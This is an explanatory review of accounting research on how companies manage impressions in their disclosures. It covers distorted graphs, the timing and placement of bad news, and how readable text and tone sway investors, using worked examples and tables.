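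GDI = (percentage change drawn ÷ percentage change in the data − 1) × 100

If the furniture maker draws its sales chart with an axis that starts at £80 million and a scale of one millimetre per £1 million, the bars are 20 mm and 30 mm tall. The second bar is 50 per cent taller than the first, although sales rose by only 10 per cent, so the index is (50 ÷ 10 − 1) × 100 = 400. An accurate graph scores zero, one that exaggerates the change scores above zero, and one that understates it scores below zero. Tufte suggested treating a graph as materially distorted if its score is more than 5 above or below zero.

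The GDI has serious limitations, as Mather, Mather and Ramsay (2005) showed in *An investigation into the measurement of graph distortion in financial reports*. *Does graph disclosure bias reduce the cost of equity capital?* (Muiño Vázquez and Trombetta, 2007) summarises the main ones. The index is undefined when the data do not change, because the formula then divides by zero. It gives the same score to every graph that shows no change, however much the data changed. When the real change is small, tiny errors produce huge scores.

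Mather and colleagues proposed the relative graph discrepancy index (RGD), which compares the last bar with the height it should have had:

RGD = (actual height of last bar − correct height) ÷ correct height

The correct height is the first bar's height multiplied by the last value and divided by the first value. In the sales chart it is 20 × 110 ÷ 100 = 22 mm, so the RGD is (30 − 22) ÷ 22 = 0.36. The table compares the two indices on this chart and four other invented charts.

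| Chart | Change in data | Change drawn | GDI | RGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, with an axis starting at £80 million | +10% | +50% | 400 | 0.36 |
| Last bar less than 1 mm too tall (51 mm instead of 50.25 mm) | +0.5% | +2% | 300 | 0.015 |
| Flat sales drawn as a large rise | 0% | +50% | undefined | 0.50 |
| Small rise drawn as flat | +1% | 0% | −100 | −0.01 |
| Large rise drawn as flat | +60% | 0% | −100 | −0.38 |

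The GDI rates a drawing error of less than a millimetre as almost as bad as the cut axis. The RGD ranks the charts more sensibly, but Mather and colleagues stress that it is not a definitive measure. Neither index detects the selective use of graphs or a carefully chosen time period.

They suggested 0.025 as the RGD equivalent of a GDI of 5. The two thresholds match exactly only when the reported number has doubled. For a rise of 10 per cent, an RGD of 0.025 corresponds to a GDI of 27.5, so researchers who use the newer index ignore some exaggerations that earlier researchers would have counted.

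### Surveys of annual reports

*The use and abuse of graphs in annual reports* (Beattie and Jones, 1992) examined the 1989 reports of 240 large UK companies. The average report had 5.9 graphs, and 65 per cent of the companies graphed at least one key financial figure. Companies with good results were significantly more likely to do so. Of these graphs, 30 per cent were materially distorted, and on average they exaggerated the underlying data by 10.7 per cent.

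Successful companies might use more graphs simply because they produce more elaborate reports. To test this, Beattie and Jones (2000), in *Changing Graph Use in Corporate Annual Reports*, followed 137 large UK companies from 1988 to 1992. Across the whole sample, companies were more likely to graph key figures when they performed better, and this also held within individual companies. The within-company result is better evidence of selectivity, because a general preference for graphs would not make a company use more of them in its good years.

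In *Impression management* (2000), Beattie and Jones also compared 300 companies in Australia, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the UK and the US. They asked whether companies were more likely to graph sales, earnings, earnings per share and dividends per share when these had risen. They found some evidence of selectivity, particularly for earnings and in the US and Australia. They also found some evidence of distortion, particularly in the US and the Netherlands. *The use of graphs in annual reports of major Italian companies* (2009) found a tendency towards selectivity among 52 companies, but it was not statistically significant.

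The next table shows how common distortion was in several surveys. The figures for the US, Australia and the 12-country sample, and the direction of distortion for the UK in 1989, come from Muiño Vázquez and Trombetta's summary of earlier work.

| Sample | Graphs materially distorted | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 240 UK companies, 1989 reports | 30% | Favourable three times as often as unfavourable |
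| 85 US and 91 UK companies, published 1997 | 24% in each country | Average exaggeration of 16% in the US and 7% in the UK |
| Australian companies, published 1999 | 34% | 21% favourable, 13% unfavourable |
| 74 companies in 12 countries, published 1998 | 68% | Not given |
| 52 Italian companies, 2005 reports | About 25% | Favourable more often |

The 68 per cent figure, from a study by Frownfelter and Fulkerson, is far higher than the others. This may be due more to which graphs the researchers counted, or how they measured them, than to differences between companies.

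Muiño Vázquez and Trombetta used the RGD to measure distortion in 259 reports by 68 Spanish companies from 1996 to 2002. The average report had 16 graphs. The average favourable distortion across a report's graphs was above the 0.025 cut-off in 38 per cent of reports, compared with 11 per cent for unfavourable distortion. Companies that disclosed more also used more graphs and distorted them more.

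Researchers have less often measured how companies choose the period a graph covers. *Investigating Presentational Change in UK Annual Reports*, which covers 1965 to 2004, found that companies commonly manipulated the length of the time series they graphed, as well as graphing selectively and distorting the scale. By 2004 every company used graphs, but slightly fewer graphed key financial figures, and graphs of other operating matters had replaced them. This gives companies more freedom, because the accounts determine far less of what an operating graph should show.

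### Sustainability reports

Companies have even more freedom in sustainability reports, which cover their social and environmental record. These reports were voluntary and largely unregulated when *Enhancement and Obfuscation Through the Use of Graphs in Sustainability Reports* (Cho, Michelon and Patten, 2012) examined them. The study took the 2006 reports of the 20 largest reporting companies in each of six countries and measured the 1,634 graphs that showed more than one year of data.

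Just over 70 per cent of the graphs showed a favourable latest change, such as a rise in recycling or a fall in energy use. About a third of the graphs were materially distorted, and just over 60 per cent of the distortions made the company look better. Smaller distortions were almost equally likely to make it look better or worse.

In the UK and the US, 24.6 per cent of graphs were materially distorted, compared with 36.7 per cent in France and Germany and 40.8 per cent in Italy and Spain. Cho and colleagues had expected this order because they thought managers would feel more accountable where investors have stronger rights and the law is better enforced. But the six-country study of annual reports found some evidence that impression management was greater in countries with strong capital markets. Managers in those countries may have more to gain from impressing shareholders in an annual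 report and more to fear from critics of a sustainability report, though neither study tested this.

### Software defaults and cut axes

The 70 per cent has the same weakness as Guillamon-Saorin's 92 per cent for press releases, since the companies may have had more improvements than setbacks to show. Cho and colleagues assumed that favourable and unfavourable trends were equally likely, and acknowledged that they could not compare the graphs with actual performance. In a companion study, *Impression management in sustainability reports*, they found that companies with worse social performance showed more impression management in their graphs of social matters, but they found no such relation for environmental performance.

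A company's graph distortions can also be mostly favourable without anyone intending it. Suppose its charting software starts every axis just below the smallest value, and nobody changes the setting. Every change, good or bad, will look too large. If 70 per cent of the company's graphs show improvements, about 70 per cent of its distortions will then be favourable.

The actual figure in the sustainability reports was just over 60 per cent. Selectivity combined with careless software settings could therefore produce as much favourable distortion as Cho and colleagues found. It could also explain why only the large distortions tended to favour the company, since a cut axis usually produces a large error, while small drawing errors occur in both directions. To produce the three-to-one ratio in the UK reports this way, about three quarters of the graphs would have to show improvements, which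 is plausible if companies mostly graph good news.

A better test would look only at graphs of worsening results. An axis that starts above zero makes a fall in profit look steeper, so it cannot explain a graph that makes the fall look milder. If companies often understate bad trends but seldom exaggerate them, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Most surveys count exaggerated good trends and understated bad ones together as favourable distortions, so their totals don't show how often companies understated bad trends.

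Managers may also have a good reason to cut an axis. If a company's market share rose from 31 to 32.5 per cent, two bars drawn from zero would look nearly identical, although the gain might be worth millions. Starting the axis at 30 makes the gain visible, but it also makes the second bar two and a half times as tall as the first and gives a GDI of 3,000. If the axis is labelled, readers can see where it starts. But Muiño Vázquez and Trombetta note that companies commonly omit the axis and scale from graphs in their annual reports, which is much harder to defend.

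The Journal of Accountancy advises starting a graph's scale at zero, or below zero if the data require it. It also suggests checking a finished graph with a ruler, by comparing the change in length between two bars with the change in the numbers.

### Effects on readers

Graphs can help readers. In a 1989 experiment by DeSanctis and Jarvenpaa, people made more accurate decisions when they had graphs as well as tables. Earlier experiments that compared graphs with tables found no significant difference between them.

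In an experiment published in 2002, Beattie and Jones found that graph distortions of more than 10 per cent affected readers' perceptions, and that readers of favourably distorted graphs formed a better impression of the company than readers of accurate ones. Taylor and Anderson had found much the same in 1986. Tufte's cut-off is lower, at 5 per cent, so surveys that use it include some distortions that may not affect readers.

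In principle, readers could use the figures in the accounts to correct the impression a distorted graph gives. Muiño Vázquez and Trombetta give two reasons to doubt that readers fully correct it. The graph usually shows the right direction of the trend, so even an expert who checks the accounts may not notice that its size is wrong. People also tend to anchor on a first impression and adjust it too little when they learn more. A graph near the front of the report could therefore influence readers who go on to study every table.

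Cardoso, de Oliveira Leite and colleagues (2024) point out in *When enough is enough* that earlier researchers had not tested selectivity, distortion and eye-catching presentation together. Readers of a real annual report may meet all three on the same page.

### Effects on the cost of capital

If distorted graphs impress investors, they should lower a company's cost of equity, the return that investors require for holding its shares. Nobody can observe this directly. Muiño Vázquez and Trombetta estimated it from the share price and analysts' forecasts of earnings per share:

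cost of equity = √((forecast for the second year − forecast for the first year) ÷ share price)

If analysts forecast earnings of €2.00 and then €2.20 a share, and the share costs €20, the estimated return is √(0.20 ÷ 20), or 10 per cent. Investors who pay €25 for the same forecasts accept a lower return of about 8.9 per cent.

The number of graphs in a report made no difference to the estimated cost of equity, but companies whose graphs had more distortion in their favour had a lower estimate. This held after controlling for debt, growth, profitability and other influences, and comparing each company only with itself over time. Unfavourable distortion had no significant effect. The effect of favourable distortion disappeared when the researchers used actual share returns instead of the estimate.

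They suggest that distorted graphs mislead individual analysts but not the market as a whole. This is hard to reconcile with their formula. If a graph persuaded analysts to forecast €2.05 and €2.30, and the share price stayed at €20, the estimated cost of equity would rise to 11.2 per cent. A lower estimate is easier to explain if the graph also impressed investors, who then paid more for the shares. The published version of the study, by Muiño and Trombetta (2009), describes the effect as significant but temporary, which would fit a price that rises too far and later falls back.

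The effect also depended on how much else the company disclosed, as scored by a panel of analysts for a Spanish business magazine. Companies with distorted graphs had a lower estimated cost of equity if they disclosed little, but a higher one if they disclosed a lot. The researchers' explanation is that other information in the report helps readers detect the distortion, and that readers who detect it trust the whole report less. The evidence is only moderate, since the pattern did not appear in one of their alternative estimates of the cost of equity.

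## When and where bad news is released

A company can state bad news clearly but release it when few people are watching, or put it where few will look. Both tactics depend on limited attention. People can take in only part of the available information, so they miss some of it or get to it late. Limited attention affects whether readers notice a fact at all, which makes it different from Bloomfield's explanation for hard-to-read reports, which is about the effort of working out what a fact implies.

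Timing is the choice of day, hour and how crowded the news is. Placement is the choice of headline, order, section or document.

### How inattention would affect a share price

*Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2008) models how limited attention should affect share prices. In the model, some investors see a company's news on the day, while the rest miss it and keep trading at the old valuation. The price therefore adjusts only partly at first and fully later. When more investors are distracted, the first move is smaller and the later one larger, but the total stays the same.

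Suppose the loss of a large customer makes the furniture maker worth £9 a share instead of £10. If 40 per cent of the reaction is delayed, the price falls by 60p at once and by 40p over the following months. If 60 per cent is delayed, it falls by 40p and then by 60p. A manager who means to hold the shares for years has no reason to prefer either, but one who plans to sell next week would get 20p more a share by announcing on the more distracting day. In the model, hiding the news also lowers the share price, because investors who have missed it face more uncertainty. The tactic is therefore worthwhile only if the news is bad enough.

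### Fridays and busy days

DellaVigna and Pollet tested the model on 143,583 quarterly earnings announcements from 1995 to mid-2006, assuming that the coming weekend distracts investors on Fridays. In *Driven to Distraction*, Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2007) looked at days when many other companies announced their earnings. The median day had 71 announcements, but one day in ten had 290 or more. The *Journal of Finance* published both studies in 2009.

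Each study compared the share returns of the companies that beat analysts' forecasts by the most with the returns of those that fell furthest short. The gap between the two groups' returns measures how strongly the market reacted to the earnings news.

| When the companies announced | Gap over the first two trading days | Gap over the next three to four months |
|---|---|---|
| Monday to Thursday | 6.6 points | 5.1 points |
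| Friday | 5.7 points | 9.8 points |
| Days with the fewest announcements | 7.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Days with the most announcements | 5.7 points | 7.4 points |

The market reacted less at first, and more later, to news released on Fridays and busy days. If the news had mattered less, both reactions would have been smaller, so the pattern supports limited investor attention as the explanation. About 62 per cent of the Friday reaction was delayed, compared with 42 per cent on other days. Using broader groups of companies, DellaVigna and Pollet estimated that the Friday reaction was about 15 per cent smaller at first and 70 per cent larger later.

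Two findings fit the theory less well. The total reaction was larger on Fridays, although the totals should be equal under the model, which suggests that the Friday news or the companies releasing it may have differed from those on other days. Most of the extra movement also appeared only about 30 trading days after the announcement, long after the weekend had ended. DellaVigna and Pollet suggest that investors may not realise what they missed until something else makes them look at the company again.

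Both studies also provide weaker evidence about hiding bad news than their overall results suggest. On Fridays, the initial reaction was weaker mainly for good news, though prices also fell somewhat less after bad news. On busy days, the immediate effect was not statistically significant for bad news alone. A possible reason, according to Hirshleifer and colleagues, is that individual investors tend to buy shares that catch their attention, whatever the news. Their purchases would limit the fall in price after a bad announcement, so a company that hides its bad news may lose that support.

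### Measuring attention directly

A share price can react weakly for many reasons besides inattention. In *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015) therefore measured what people did after 120,165 announcements made between 2000 and 2011. They counted news articles, downloads of the company's filing and Google searches for its share symbol, and measured how quickly analysts updated their forecasts. The last row of the table shows their estimates of how bad the news was, applied to a company with a $50 share price.

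| | After trading hours | Busiest days compared with quietest | Fridays |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 7% fewer | 12% fewer | No significant difference |
| Speed of analysts' updates | 7% slower | 4% slower | No significant difference |
| Downloads of the filing | 19% fewer | 30% fewer | More |
| Google searches | No significant difference | 2% fewer | No significant difference |
| Earnings relative to forecast | 3.5 cents a share worse | 5 cents worse | 9.5 cents worse |

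The after-hours and busy-day results are consistent with managers hiding bad news. Managers also have the opportunity to time their announcements, since 88 per cent of companies set their announcement date only after the quarter had ended, when they probably had a good idea of the results. In a single year, 82 per cent of companies changed the weekday of their announcement at least once. Most of these changes were probably innocent, but they make a strategic change hard to spot. When companies moved to times that get more attention, their news tended to be better.

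The typical company announced its release date two weeks ahead. Companies that gave less notice had worse news, and after their releases, analysts updated their forecasts more slowly and fewer people downloaded the filing.

The Friday results are puzzling because the news was worst on Fridays, the only one of these times when attention was no lower. deHaan and colleagues conclude that managers either wrongly believe attention is lower on Fridays or have some other motive. Investors seem to have noticed that Friday announcements bring bad news. When a company scheduled its announcement for a Friday, its share price fell by about 0.28 per cent over the three days around the scheduling notice, before anyone outside the company had seen the results. Companies that scheduled announcements for after hours or busy days saw no such immediate fall.

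### The companies that announce on Fridays

If attention is normal on Fridays, the weak price reaction that DellaVigna and Pollet found needs another explanation. Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday announcements special?*, argue that the cause is selection bias. Companies choose their announcement days, and those that sometimes choose Friday may get weaker reactions on whatever day they announce.

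Suppose 100 companies always get a reaction of 4 per cent and make a fifth of their announcements on Fridays. Another 100 always get 7 per cent and never announce on a Friday. The average Friday reaction is then 4 per cent, while the average for other days, which includes both groups, is about 5.7 per cent. Friday appears to weaken the reaction by about 1.7 percentage points, although the day makes no difference to any company.

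Vedrashko (2016), in a summary with the same title as the article, describes a test with two steps:

1. Compare companies that have announced on a Friday at least once with those that never have, using only their Monday-to-Thursday announcements. If Friday itself causes the weak reaction, the two groups should get the same reaction on these days.
2. Take only the companies that have announced on a Friday, and compare their Friday announcements with their announcements on other days.

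The researchers applied the test to announcements of earnings, mergers, dividend changes, share repurchases and new share issues. For all five, the companies that sometimes announced on Fridays got weaker reactions on every weekday, and the reactions to their Friday announcements were no different from those on other days. The test's main advantage over adding controls is that it does not require knowing what makes these companies different. Controls can only remove differences that researchers have thought of and measured.

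An earlier version of the work traced the weak Friday reaction to announcements made after trading hours. According to a seminar abstract from the Tinbergen Institute (2013), the effect disappeared when the researchers matched these announcements with similar companies' announcements on other evenings, and also when they controlled for permanent differences between companies.

DellaVigna and Pollet had partly anticipated the objection. To make the comparison fairer, they repeated their analysis on companies that made between 10 and 90 per cent of their announcements on Fridays. The initial Friday effect was smaller than in the full sample, as Michaely and colleagues would predict, but the later effect was larger. Selection therefore explains the weak first reaction better than the later price movement.

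Researchers also disagree about whether the US Friday effect remains for earnings announcements after correcting for selection. Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, say that it does, but that it disappears for every other kind of announcement. Michaely and colleagues say it disappears for earnings too. In Australia, where companies must disclose important news promptly throughout the year, Chapple and colleagues found no sign that investors neglect Friday announcements.

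The evidence that managers save bad news for Fridays is much stronger. In *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, an earlier version of their study, DellaVigna and Pollet found that Friday announcements were 45 per cent more likely to contain a negative surprise. In *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news*, Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016) found that companies released their worst earnings news on Friday evenings. Insiders then traded in the direction of the news, and share prices went on moving further than after announcements at any other time. The insider trading suggests that some managers expected the price to adjust slowly. The remaining Friday effect is therefore mostly a pattern in what managers do, and there is little good evidence that investors in general are less attentive on Fridays.

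The general public may miss Friday news that professional investors would catch. Marginal Revolution's *Release Bad News on a Friday* (2019) quotes a study of official warnings about drug side effects. People shared the Friday warnings 34 per cent less on social media, and 23 to 66 per cent fewer news articles mentioned them, though the Friday warnings may have been less important to begin with. Health regulators issue these warnings, so the study doesn't show whether drug companies time their own news.

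### What comes first in a press release

Researchers have studied placement mostly in earnings press releases, which are short enough for a reader to see everything. Bowen, Davis and Matsumoto (2005) studied which profit figure companies put first. Many could choose between profit under the standard accounting rules and a "pro forma" figure that left out some costs. Cheng, Roulstone and Van Buskirk (2018), in *Are Investors Influenced by the Order of Information in Earnings Press Releases?*, report that companies in the 2005 study emphasised figures that made them look better, but also figures that were more useful for valuing the company. Investors gave more weight to whichever figure the company emphasised. The result therefore supports both the view that companies use emphasis to look better and the view that they use it to inform investors. A US rule enacted in 2002 bars companies from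 giving pro forma figures more prominence than the standard ones.

Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are a clearer case because they are usually bad news. In 2009, Files, Swanson and Tse compared restatements announced in the headline of a press release with "stealth" restatements, which companies mentioned only further down or in a note to the figures. After stealth restatements, share prices fell less and shareholders were less likely to sue. However, companies have good reason to keep trivial corrections out of the headline, so part of the difference may reflect how serious the errors were.

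Headlines can also promote good news. Huang, Nekrasov and Teoh (2018) counted the figures in each headline. "Sales up 12%, profit up 30%" has two, while "Furniture maker reports third-quarter results" has none. In the 2013 draft that Cheng and colleagues describe, more profitable companies put more figures in their headlines, and the market reacted more strongly to those announcements. Huang, Nekrasov and Teoh concluded that managers put good figures in headlines strategically and that investors with limited attention overreact to them.

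Cheng and colleagues studied the order of the whole text and found instead that companies tended to put their good news early. They scored the tone of each sentence in 62,545 press releases from 2005 to 2012 and compared the first fifth of each release with the whole. The first fifth was more positive on average, and the tone became steadily more negative towards the end. US press releases usually close with a legal warning about forecasts, which could account for some of that decline.

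Profitable companies put good news early in the release, but loss-making ones did not, and their openings were on average slightly more negative than the rest of the release. If managers simply put the best news first to distract readers, loss-making companies would have at least as much reason to do it. Cheng and colleagues also found that good news came earlier when analysts were too pessimistic about the next quarter. It did not come earlier at companies that later restated their accounts or used an abnormally positive tone.

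Investors responded to the order of news within a release. Share returns around the announcement were 0.4 percentage points higher when good news appeared one standard deviation earlier, and 0.7 points higher for a similar increase in the positive tone of the whole release. Prices then continued to move in the same direction, whereas they should have reversed if the order had misled investors. Managers seem to have put the most important news first, as journalists do, and investors seem to have read the releases that way.

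The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because a headline with several growth figures differs from a cheerful opening section. But Cheng and colleagues' study tests for motive only indirectly. A restatement or an unusually positive tone identifies only some of the managers who might want to mislead, so finding no link does not show that none of them use the order of information to do so.

### Spreading the tone and choosing what to post

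Managers can also confine bad news to one part of an earnings call or spread it throughout. Suppose two managers each use ten negative words. One uses all ten in a single answer about a closed factory, while the other uses them in remarks about sales, costs, staff and the outlook. An ordinary tone score is the same for both, although the second manager's company appears to have wider problems.

Allee and DeAngelis measured this difference in 2015 by comparing how evenly positive and negative words were spread through earnings calls. Cheng and colleagues report that the spread was related to both companies' performance and managers' incentives to influence how others saw the company. This gives some support to the impression management reading, but a problem that affects every division will naturally come up throughout the call. The measure also does not capture order, so it cannot show whether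 the manager left the bad news until last.

Companies can also publish all their results in the required documents and then promote only the good ones on social media. Yang and Liu (2017), in *Accounting narratives and impression management on social media*, studied how FTSE 100 companies, the largest listed in London, tweeted about their 2014 results. Companies with rising profits posted and promoted more tweets about earnings than those with falling profits, and received more engagement from readers. Yang and Liu also cite Jung and colleagues, who found that companies were more likely to tweet good earnings news than bad.

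Two companies in the index, HSBC and Intertek, had tweeted about their results in earlier years but did not do so for 2014, when their profits fell. Yang and Liu suggest that they may have wanted to avoid extra media attention. Two cases cannot establish this, since a company may stop tweeting for other reasons. Selective posting is still easier to detect than most kinds of placement, because anyone can compare a company's posts with its full public results.

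### Bad news on page 150

Suppose the furniture maker has breached the terms of a £40 million loan, so its bank can demand the money back at once. The company discloses this accurately, in full and in plain words, in a note on page 150 of its annual report. Whether the company has obfuscated depends on whether putting the fact there makes it harder to find.

You can't tell from the page number alone whether a company meant to hide bad news. Notes on loans belong near the back of an annual report, and a lender or analyst will go straight to them. Moving the details to page 2 would help those readers very little and would push something else back. If the front of the report has never discussed the company's finances, the company has probably just followed convention.

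The case changes if the chief executive's letter on page 2 says that the company "has the support of its bank". Readers who stop there will draw the wrong conclusion because they never reach the accurate note on page 150. The company also looks worse if last year's letter said it had met all its loan terms and this year's letter doesn't mention them, because it has shown that it considers the subject important enough for page 2 when the news is good. Readers can make the same comparison for adverse findings in an AI developer's system card.

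The effect also depends on who the readers are. If enough professional investors read the note, the share price will reflect it, so someone who buys shares without reading that far will still pay roughly the right price. This doesn't protect a supplier deciding whether to deliver timber on credit or an employee deciding whether to turn down another job. Searching the document helps only those who already suspect a problem with the loan.

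The research offers little evidence on how much placing information so far back reduces attention to it. The press releases Cheng and colleagues studied averaged 77 sentences, and even in these short documents the order was related to how investors reacted. Position probably matters more in a document of several hundred pages, but professional readers know where to look in an annual report, which makes position matter less.

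## How nonprofessional readers judge what they read

Share prices mostly reflect the judgement of professional investors, who can see through much of what companies write. A nonprofessional reader, such as a retired teacher with a few shares, is less able to do so. Researchers can study such readers in experiments by giving different people different wordings of the same facts. Market data seldom allow this comparison, because companies that write differently usually have different facts to report.

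### Processing fluency

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to take in information. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, explain that people judge by this feeling as well as by the content. When something is easy to perceive, people like it better, and if it is a statement, they are more likely to think it true. Song and Schwarz (2010) make a similar point in the title of their short review, *If it's easy to read, it's easy to do, pretty, good, and true*.

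Information can be easy to take in for reasons that have nothing to do with the facts. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list the contrast between text and background, the legibility of handwriting and fonts, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. Readers may trust a sentence about falling sales less when it is printed in pale grey than in black.

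Under the fluency account, people read the text, and the effort of reading it affects their judgement without their noticing, whereas in Bloomfield's account, investors decide, perhaps sensibly, that a difficult note isn't worth their time.

### One press release in two versions

Rennekamp (2012), in *Processing Fluency and Investors' Reactions to Disclosure Readability*, tested whether fluency affects small investors. Participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do short tasks for small payments, read either an easier or a harder text containing either good or bad news. According to The Living Library, one version was a soft drink company's actual press release and the other was an edit that followed the SEC's Plain English Handbook. Participants then judged what the company was worth.

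People who read the easier version raised their valuations more after good news and lowered them more after bad news.

Rennekamp also tested why this happened. The more readable version felt easier to process, and this feeling made participants more confident that they could rely on the disclosure. The feeling of ease also made managers seem more credible, though readability had no direct effect on their credibility.

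Suppose readers would change their valuation of the furniture maker by 10 per cent after an easy text and by 6 per cent after a hard one (the numbers are invented). Clear writing would then add four percentage points to the rise after good news, while unclear writing would take four points off the fall after bad news. Managers who understood this would produce the pattern Li found in annual reports. They would also have reason to make good news easier to read, as the managers did in the experiment by Asay, Libby and Rennekamp.

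A stronger reaction is not necessarily more accurate. In a further test, Rennekamp told participants that disclosures can vary in readability, and those who had read the easier version then made their valuations less extreme. They may have realised that the easy wording had swayed them, or they may have taken the remark as a hint to change their answers. Psychologists have also found that people who notice an irrelevant cause of difficulty, such as a bad font, can overcorrect for it. The revised valuations may therefore be no more accurate than the original ones.

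### Making only the bad comparison hard to read

Managers usually have both good and bad news to report. The furniture maker might beat its own profit forecast but earn less than a year ago. *How Does Readability Influence Investors' Judgments?* (Tan, Wang and Zhou, 2015) cites a study of 52,123 company-years in which 37 per cent had a similar conflict when earnings were compared with analysts' forecasts and with the previous year's earnings. It also describes two companies that seem to have made their better news easier to read. United Airlines reported an operating loss for the last quarter of 2012 but put its good news in bullet points. Eli Lilly also used bullet points for its good news in the third quarter of 2013, and described its fall in net income in language that seemed harder to read.

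To test whether this works, Tan and colleagues gave 131 MBA students a four-paragraph earnings release based on a real company. The release compared the quarter's results with the company's earlier forecast and with the same quarter a year before. The researchers varied three things, which made eight versions:

- whether the company had beaten or missed its forecast
- whether most of its results were better or worse than a year ago
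- whether the paragraph on the year-ago comparison used short sentences and a table or bullet points, or long sentences and neither

The students then used a scale from −5 to +5 to rate how much they agreed that earnings would be strong and the share price would rise. The table shows the average ratings.

| Company's results | Year-ago comparison easy to read | Year-ago comparison hard to read | Effect of hard text |
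|---|---|---|---|
| Beat forecast, better than last year | 0.47 | 0.41 | −0.06 |
| Missed forecast, worse than last year | −0.75 | −0.78 | −0.03 |
| Missed forecast, better than last year | 1.59 | −0.36 | −1.95 |
| Beat forecast, worse than last year | −1.17 | 0.17 | +1.34 |

Readability made almost no difference to the students' ratings when a company's comparisons with its forecast and with last year pointed the same way, but it made a large difference when they conflicted. Students rated a company that had beaten its forecast but done worse than last year 1.34 points higher if the bad comparison was hard to read. Hard text could just as easily obscure good news. When the comparison with last year was hard to read, ratings did not differ significantly between companies that had improved and companies that had got worse.

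The explanation also differed from Rennekamp's. Tan and colleagues asked the students whether sales, earnings per share and other figures had risen, fallen or stayed the same, without letting them turn back to check. In the mixed cases, readers of the easier text understood the results better, and this understanding explained their ratings. The ratings were unrelated to how easy the text had felt (correlation 0.07). If that is right, hard text affects how readers judge mixed news by making them misunderstand the results, which is more serious than a vague loss of trust.

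The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. Each version had only 15 to 18 readers, and their answers varied so much that a difference between two averages had to be about 1.5 points to be significant on the usual two-sided test. The 1.95-point effect on good news is well above that threshold. The 1.34-point effect on bad news, the one that matters for obfuscation, is significant only on the one-sided test, which Tan and colleagues used because they had predicted the effect's direction. The students who read easy text also gave a company that had missed its forecast a higher rating than one that had succeeded on both comparisons (1.59 against 0.47). That difference could well be due to chance, which shows how noisy these averages are.

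A second experiment gives some support. Tan and colleagues varied the readability of the forecast comparison for a company that had beaten its forecast but done worse than the year before. Readers again judged the company's prospects more favourably when the good comparison was easier to read.

When all the news pointed one way, Rennekamp found an effect and Tan and colleagues did not, possibly because she compared two versions of a whole release while they changed one paragraph of four. Fluency is also hard to measure separately. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers usually measure it by asking how hard the text was to process, which is nearly the same as the question used to check that the hard version was harder. Tan and colleagues also asked about understanding only after the ratings, so a student who had already formed a good impression might have misremembered a fall as a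 rise.

The hard and easy versions differed in sentence length and layout but not in vocabulary, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of long words, one of the two components of the Fog index. The bullet points may have affected the result as much as sentence length did.

### Positive, vivid and concrete wording

The effect of positive wording depends on the reader. In an experiment published in 2014, Tan, Wang and Zhou varied the tone of the first part of an earnings release and the readability of the rest. Tone affected readers' earnings forecasts more when the later text was hard to read. Positive language raised the forecasts of less sophisticated investors and lowered those of more sophisticated ones.

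That fits the idea that people rely on tone when they can't follow the substance. A confused novice may accept the positive opening, while an experienced reader wonders why a report that sounds positive is so hard to follow. *Linguistic tone and the small trader* (2018) similarly describes laboratory evidence that less sophisticated investors are more likely to use mental shortcuts when they interpret tone. A company that combines positive language with dense text therefore takes a risk, because the effect depends on who reads it.

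The same reader can also react both ways. *Too Good to be True!*, a study of how nonprofessional investors read the management discussion, predicts that optimistic and confident language will directly make them more willing to invest but indirectly make them less willing. The company gains only if the direct effect is larger. The average effect could be close to zero even if the language affected every reader.

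"Sales jumped" and "sales increased" are both positive in tone, but the first is more vivid. In *Who Believes the Hype?*, Hales, Kuang and Venkataraman (2011) kept tone constant and varied only vividness. They found that vivid language mainly influenced investors whose positions conflicted with the news, such as people who were betting that a share would fall and then read good news about it. A company could therefore use vivid wording to persuade doubters, who are the readers one might expect to be hardest to fool.

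Concrete wording is harder to criticise because the SEC encourages companies to use it. In *Does concrete language in disclosures increase willingness to invest?*, Elliott, Rennekamp and White (2015) found in two experiments that investors were significantly more willing to invest when a prospectus highlighted concrete language. For example, a furniture maker could write "we make oak tables in Leeds" instead of "we are a manufacturer of quality household products". A reader learns a little more from the first sentence, but not whether the tables sell at a profit.

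Concrete language can therefore help companies manage impressions as well as help readers resist it. A company could describe its products concretely and its debts in general terms, and readers would find the attractive part easier to picture. Siano and Wysocki found that profitable companies put more numbers in their prose, and those numbers may make good news more persuasive as well as more precise.

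Unclear writing may also harm the company that uses it. Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp (2017) found that people who had read a less readable disclosure were more influenced by information from outside the company, because they felt less able to judge the company from its own account. A manager who obscures bad news may soften the first reaction, but then has less influence over how readers take the next newspaper article or analyst's report. That does the manager no harm if the coverage is favourable, but if a journalist has found the breached loan on page 150, the hard text could make the damage worse.

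### Small investors' own trades

Participants in most of these experiments had to read the text, but real investors can ignore it, and many seem to do so when it is difficult. Brian Miller found in 2010 that small investors traded less around the filing date when a company's 10-K was harder to read. In 2013, Alastair Lawrence found from records of individual investors' holdings that they invested more in companies with clear and concise reports, and earned higher returns when the reports were clearer. The preference for clear reports was weaker among frequent traders and people who knew more about finance.

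These findings agree with the experiments in that hard text weakens small investors' reactions. But they suggest that it often keeps small investors from buying at all, rather than misleading them. The companies may also differ in ways other than how clearly they write. A local supermarket chain is easier to describe than a maker of industrial lasers, and would probably attract more small investors even if both wrote equally well.

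The risk is greater for people who already own the shares. If the price adjusts slowly to bad news, a small shareholder who missed the news has lost a chance to sell before the price falls further. The evidence on whether prices adjust slowly conflicts. Tan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by You and Zhang that found investors underreacted to 10-Ks that were hard to read, while Li found no relation between readability and later returns.

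Professional analysts do some of the reading for other investors. Lehavy, Li and Merkley found in 2011 that companies with less readable 10-Ks had more analysts following them, and that these analysts put more effort into their reports. But their forecasts were less accurate and differed more from one another. So analysts made up for only part of the difficulty, though complicated companies would be harder to forecast even if their 10-Ks were clearly written. Small investors who relied on analysts for these companies would have been using less accurate forecasts.

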